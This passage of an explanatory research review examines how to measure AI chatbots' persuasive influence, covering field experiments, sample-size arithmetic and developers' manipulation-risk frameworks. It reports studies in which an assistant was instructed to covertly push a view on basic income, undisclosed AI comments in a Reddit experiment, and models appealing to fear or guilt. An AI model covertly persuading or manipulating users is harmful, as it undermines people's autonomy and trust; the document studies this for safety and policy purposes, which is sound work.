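Survey experiments also leave out conditions that could make AI more persuasive. Velez and colleagues point out that participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real user may have talked to the same one for months. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form attachments to them. They offer no data on this, however, and expect long-term use to be expensive.

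The eight-week test combined trust with covert persuasion but not with a strong argument, because the familiar assistant made only passing remarks and a separate chatbot argued openly. The earlier test, about social media, came closer because people discussed the topic directly with the familiar assistant. That assistant moved opinions less than half as far as the unfamiliar chatbot did on basic income, so there is no sign that a few weeks of familiarity make an assistant much more persuasive. But the topics and instructions differed, and no group discussed social media with an unfamiliar assistant.

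Randomized trials have tested chatbot memory directly and found small effects or none, but they haven't reported whether memory helps a chatbot change someone's mind about a particular issue.

The effect of repetition is also mostly untested. People in the covert group encountered too few arguments to test it. Borrowers in China got repeated calls, but the experiment randomized who made the first few, not the number of calls. A UC San Diego research brief on election messages recommends repeating them because the effect of a single message fades fairly quickly, but lists the effect of repetition among the things researchers don't yet know. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, because the AI's advantage shrinks so much over time, its influence in practice may depend on how often people talk to it.

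The most convincing field evidence on people who arrive with their own question comes only from shopping. Shoppers who had written to customer service spent more when a chatbot answered than when nobody did, though some of that gain may reflect ordinary help rather than persuasion. In the Reddit experiment, posters had asked to hear opposing arguments, but there was no comparison group of posts without AI comments.

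Nobody has run the equivalent test in politics. A voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure judicial race has chosen the moment, wants an answer and may have no firm opinion. Nobody has to pay to reach this voter, and the decision may be only minutes away. The first two factors in the campaign example would then barely reduce the chatbot's effect, and the last might not reduce it much either. A survey experiment that assigns people a subject they already have views on could easily underestimate the chatbot's influence on such voters.

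## What field studies still cannot measure

A field experiment with voters who ask a chatbot for advice would face problems that have limited nearly every study so far. The effect is likely to be small, no two people have the same conversation, and ballots are secret. Better designs can reduce most of these problems, but they usually need more participants or help from the companies that run the chatbots.

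### Small effects need large samples

A researcher can work out in advance how many people an experiment needs. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect (80 percent power). *R²* is the share of the variation in final answers that the researcher can predict from earlier information, such as people's previous answers to the same question.

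Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD in the eight-week experiment. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 13,600 people per group if the analysis uses no background information (*R²* = 0), or about 2,700 if earlier answers explain four fifths of the variation (*R²* = 0.8).

Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, and the precision of their estimate implies that these explained roughly four fifths of the variation. But they had only 1,154 people in one group and 1,412 in the other. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an experiment of that size has about a 60 percent chance of detecting it with the one-sided test they used, and slightly under a 50 percent chance with a two-sided test. An exact repeat could easily find no significant effect without contradicting the original.

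Recruiting enough people for a larger version of the study would be hard. The researchers sent 4.97 million invitations, and 2,566 people answered the final survey. At that rate, getting 2,700 people in each of two groups would take about 10.5 million invitations, and the three states had only 12.1 million voters with usable email addresses.

Identifying who is most affected requires even more participants. The estimated effect was 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not. If that difference is real, it matters a great deal for long-term chatbot use. Detecting it reliably would take more than 8,000 people per group, even with the same background information and equal numbers of trusting and distrusting users.

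The cheapest way to reduce the required sample is to ask people the same questions several times before the experiment, although this may also make their opinions firmer. Increasing the share of the treated group that receives the argument helps too, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of that share. If only half the group receives the argument, the experiment needs four times as many people. Researchers can recruit people whose past conversations suggest they are likely to raise the subject, but the result then applies only to people like them.

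### An adaptive treatment is not one treatment

Researchers assign people to a chatbot instruction, but the text each person reads also depends on the model and on what the person writes. For example, the covert assistant raised basic income more often when it was told to favour the policy than when it was told to oppose it, even though the two instructions differed only in the words that set its side. In the first week, 29 percent of people with the favourable version encountered the subject, compared with 16 percent of those with the opposing version.

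An estimate from a field study that tests one instruction to a chatbot describes that instruction's effect only for the models, users and weeks studied. Companies often update their chatbots, so the system may have changed by the time the results appear. Researchers can limit this problem by using the same model version throughout the study and saving every reply.

Researchers can also randomize any change they make during a study. If Velez and colleagues had given the added economic news and conversation topics to a random half of users instead of to everyone, they could have tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion.

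Comparing long conversations with short ones is misleading because people help decide how long a conversation lasts. In a hypothetical example, half the participants are open to the argument, stay for ten turns and move 6 points, while the other half are unreceptive, leave after three turns and move 2 points. Long conversations then seem three times as persuasive, even if everyone had made up their mind by the third turn.

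The error can also be in the opposite direction. A chatbot may keep trying to persuade someone who resists, so the longest conversations could include many failures. This may explain an odd result from Akbulut and colleagues, who found that people were persuaded less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals might put people off, or the model might have used them after other arguments failed.

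Researchers can address this by randomizing the feature they want to study. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they limited the length and speed of an AI's replies. To study duration, a researcher could end conversations after a randomly chosen number of turns and count everyone in their assigned group, including those who left early.

### Outcomes that cannot replace one another

No single outcome captures persuasion, because other things can move each of the usual measures.

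| Outcome | What it records | What else can change it | A useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rating | A stated view | Politeness, or guessing the study's aim | The same question months later, in an apparently unrelated survey |
| Forum award | Public credit for a reply | Courtesy, or a concession on a detail | Private ratings before and after the discussion |
| Repayment | Money received by a date | A reminder, or a change in income | Later payments and other debts |
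| Purchase | Money spent at one shop | Help finding a product, or a discount | Repeat purchases and spending elsewhere |
| Vote | Turnout, but not the choice | A reminder that an election is near | Official counts from randomly assigned voting districts |

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and two kinds of action in the same people, and the results varied by topic. On public policy, people who talked with the AI were more likely to sign a petition than people who read information cards, but not detectably more likely to donate. On investments, they were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, but not more likely to ask to meet a financial adviser. On health supplements, the AI changed some beliefs but had no detectable effect on either action.

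Even the petition result doesn't show whether the AI made people more willing to act on their opinions. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the AI's side, so a conversation could raise the count just by changing people's opinions.

The link between belief and action also varied between countries. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to commit to an action on health and public policy, although fewer of them became more convinced of the position they already leaned toward. An estimate from one country of how often opinions lead to actions could be badly wrong for another.

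Researchers can at least measure the action they care about and name it as the main outcome before they start. If they choose the main outcome afterwards from a rating, a petition and a donation, they have three chances to find a statistically significant result.

### Missing answers, polite answers and contact between groups

Long studies lose participants. In the first survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 people answered again after five weeks. Dropout is most damaging when the treatment causes it, for instance if people stop answering because a pushy chatbot annoyed them.

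About 81 percent of each group in the eight-week experiment answered the final survey, and those who did were similar across groups on 20 measured characteristics. This is reassuring, but dropout could still have biased the result. The measured effect is so small that the average across the whole covert group would be zero if the missing 19 percent had moved about 0.15 SD away from the assistant's side. Nothing suggests that this happened.

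Researchers can contact a random sample of the people who dropped out and offer them a larger payment to answer a few questions. Public records also help because they cover people who ignore surveys. Researchers who recruit from voter files can check whether each participant voted.

Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. A delayed survey or a cover story reduces this problem. In the investment study, Akbulut and colleagues told people that they were testing a new financial platform, and afterwards explained the real purpose in a video and a written text, followed by a compulsory quiz. However, using a cover story means deceiving participants, if only briefly.

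Influence can also spread to the comparison group. Suppose a chatbot moves its user by 1 point, and the user then moves a friend in the comparison group by 0.3 points. The measured difference is 0.7 points, although the chatbot moved the two people by a total of 1.3. This was probably a minor problem in the eight-week experiment, whose few thousand participants were scattered across three states, but it could be serious in a study of a chatbot that half a town uses.

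Assigning everyone in a town or voting district to the same treatment keeps most of this influence inside one group. But neighbours resemble each other, so each extra person from the same town adds less information. Compared with assigning individuals, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and *ρ* is the share of variation that lies between towns. With 50 people per town and 2 percent of the variation between towns, the study needs about twice as many people.

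### What people would have read or heard instead

A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with, and a weak alternative makes it look strong. The problem is clearest in Akbulut and colleagues' health study, where the AI seemed least persuasive. The cards given to the comparison group carried invented reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. A model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

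*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a public summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true compared with the cards, but it doesn't show that people resist AI advice about health better than advice about money. The model may also have followed stricter built-in rules on medical subjects, which would make its conversations duller. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

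The researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window during the study, to keep them from discovering that the charities were fictitious. So they couldn't check anything elsewhere, whereas someone choosing a supplement at home might search for its name, read complaints and ask a relative.

The right comparison group depends on the question. A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs a group without one, while a researcher trying to isolate persuasion needs a group that gets the same facts. A study estimating what chatbots change in an election should let the comparison group use whatever they otherwise would, such as a search engine, television or a well-informed friend. A large study could include all three groups, but each added group needs thousands more people.

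### Who holds the data

The companies that run popular chatbots could solve several of these problems. They can assign millions of users to different versions of a chatbot, link each user's conversations over months and record every reply. They don't usually know what users believe, but they could survey them.

Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or around 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy or social issues more broadly came up in about 5.75 percent. Researchers outside the company can't draw a similar sample, follow the people in it or find out whether the recommendations affected their votes.

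Academics can build their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did, but it will be new to its users, and most people invited to try it will ignore the invitation. Other outsiders have to rely on chats that users chose to share or figures that companies chose to publish, neither of which involves random assignment.

### What developers and public bodies assess

AI developers test persuasion mainly to judge whether a new model is safe to release. OpenAI originally made persuasion one of four risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to assess whether models could cause severe harm. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium" risk rating for political persuasion primarily on how persuasive raters found the model's messages, without experimental evidence that the messages had changed anyone's attitude.

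OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed, but slow influence over many conversations is a poor fit for the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

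Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter (Fortune, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks needing more research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. It defines capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can catch an influence operation, but on its own it doesn't measure how much users' opinions have changed.

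Google DeepMind took the opposite course and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this threshold exploratory. The 2026 version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

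The studies by Akbulut and colleagues are the public basis for Google's testing, which already covers its Gemini 3 Pro model. King describes their method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but a note in the same article cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour outside it. The caution is justified because each participant had one sitting with the model, and a single sitting can miss influence that takes months. Google itself assumes, in its reasoning about security, that harm from manipulation would develop comparatively slowly.

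Outsiders also have little say in whether a model has reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that the company relies on its own judgment and doesn't specify when outside experts would take part. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

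The UK AI Security Institute has done some of the most useful work of any public body. Five of the eight researchers who compared AI with expert human persuaders are affiliated with it. Unlike most company assessments, their experiments measured real donations and tested the AI against skilled human persuaders. But they too studied paid volunteers in separate conversations.

No experiment can measure all of the risk. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to participants. Experiments can measure small, reversible effects, and regulators then have to judge whether larger ones are likely.

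### Designs that would help

A long-term panel would recruit people openly, give them an assistant and follow them for a year or more. Participants would agree at the start that the assistant might sometimes argue for a position, without knowing when or on which subject. Each person's assistant could argue for a position on two issues chosen at random from ten, leaving the other eight for comparison. The study would need fewer participants because each would provide data on issues with and without persuasion.

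Participants must consent to the possibility of hidden persuasion, and should learn afterwards what the assistant argued. In some situations, the assistant should not try to persuade people at all. In their earlier test about social media, Velez and colleagues told the assistant to stop arguing if a user showed distress and to direct the person to suitable help. A panel could apply the same rule to medical and financial emergencies, and stop all arguments about candidates or ballot measures before an election.

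Randomized encouragement would be a good way to study voters who ask chatbots about obscure races. Researchers would invite a random half of the participants to take their election questions to an ordinary chatbot and the other half to use a search engine. Both invitations would similarly prompt people to think about the election, so a difference between the groups would more likely come from the tool. But many people would ignore the invitation. If it raised chatbot use by 20 percentage points and changed the additional users' views by 0.1 SD, the average effect would be 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 7,800 people per group with excellent background information on them, and about 39,000 without any.

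Chatbots can get voting rules wrong, so the researchers would have to give every participant the official dates and instructions. They also shouldn't pay people to vote or to report a particular choice.

Campaigns could measure the combined effect of months of AI contact, rather than of a single round of texts, by keeping a holdout group. This would be a random share of voters whom they never contact with AI. An outside organization should register the plan before the election and publish the result even if it makes the campaign or its vendor look bad. Withholding a persuasive message harms nobody, but a campaign that sends corrections about polling places should send them to the holdout group too.

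Experiments inside AI companies could detect the smallest effects. With 50,000 survey answers in each group, they could detect an average difference of about 0.018 SD, half the size of the covert effect, even without background questions. Independent auditors would hold the registered plan and the list of group assignments and recalculate the results from anonymized data. They would also need the right to publish without the company's approval.

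Ethical limits are strictest here because most users would not have volunteered for a study, and the Reddit experiment showed how people react when they find out afterwards. A company shouldn't secretly instruct its assistant to push a political view to find out whether it works. It could instead randomize changes it has good reason to make anyway, such as an update meant to reduce political slant or excessive agreement with users, and survey users who consent. If the two groups' opinions diverge over the following months, the difference shows how much the older version influenced users compared with the new one.
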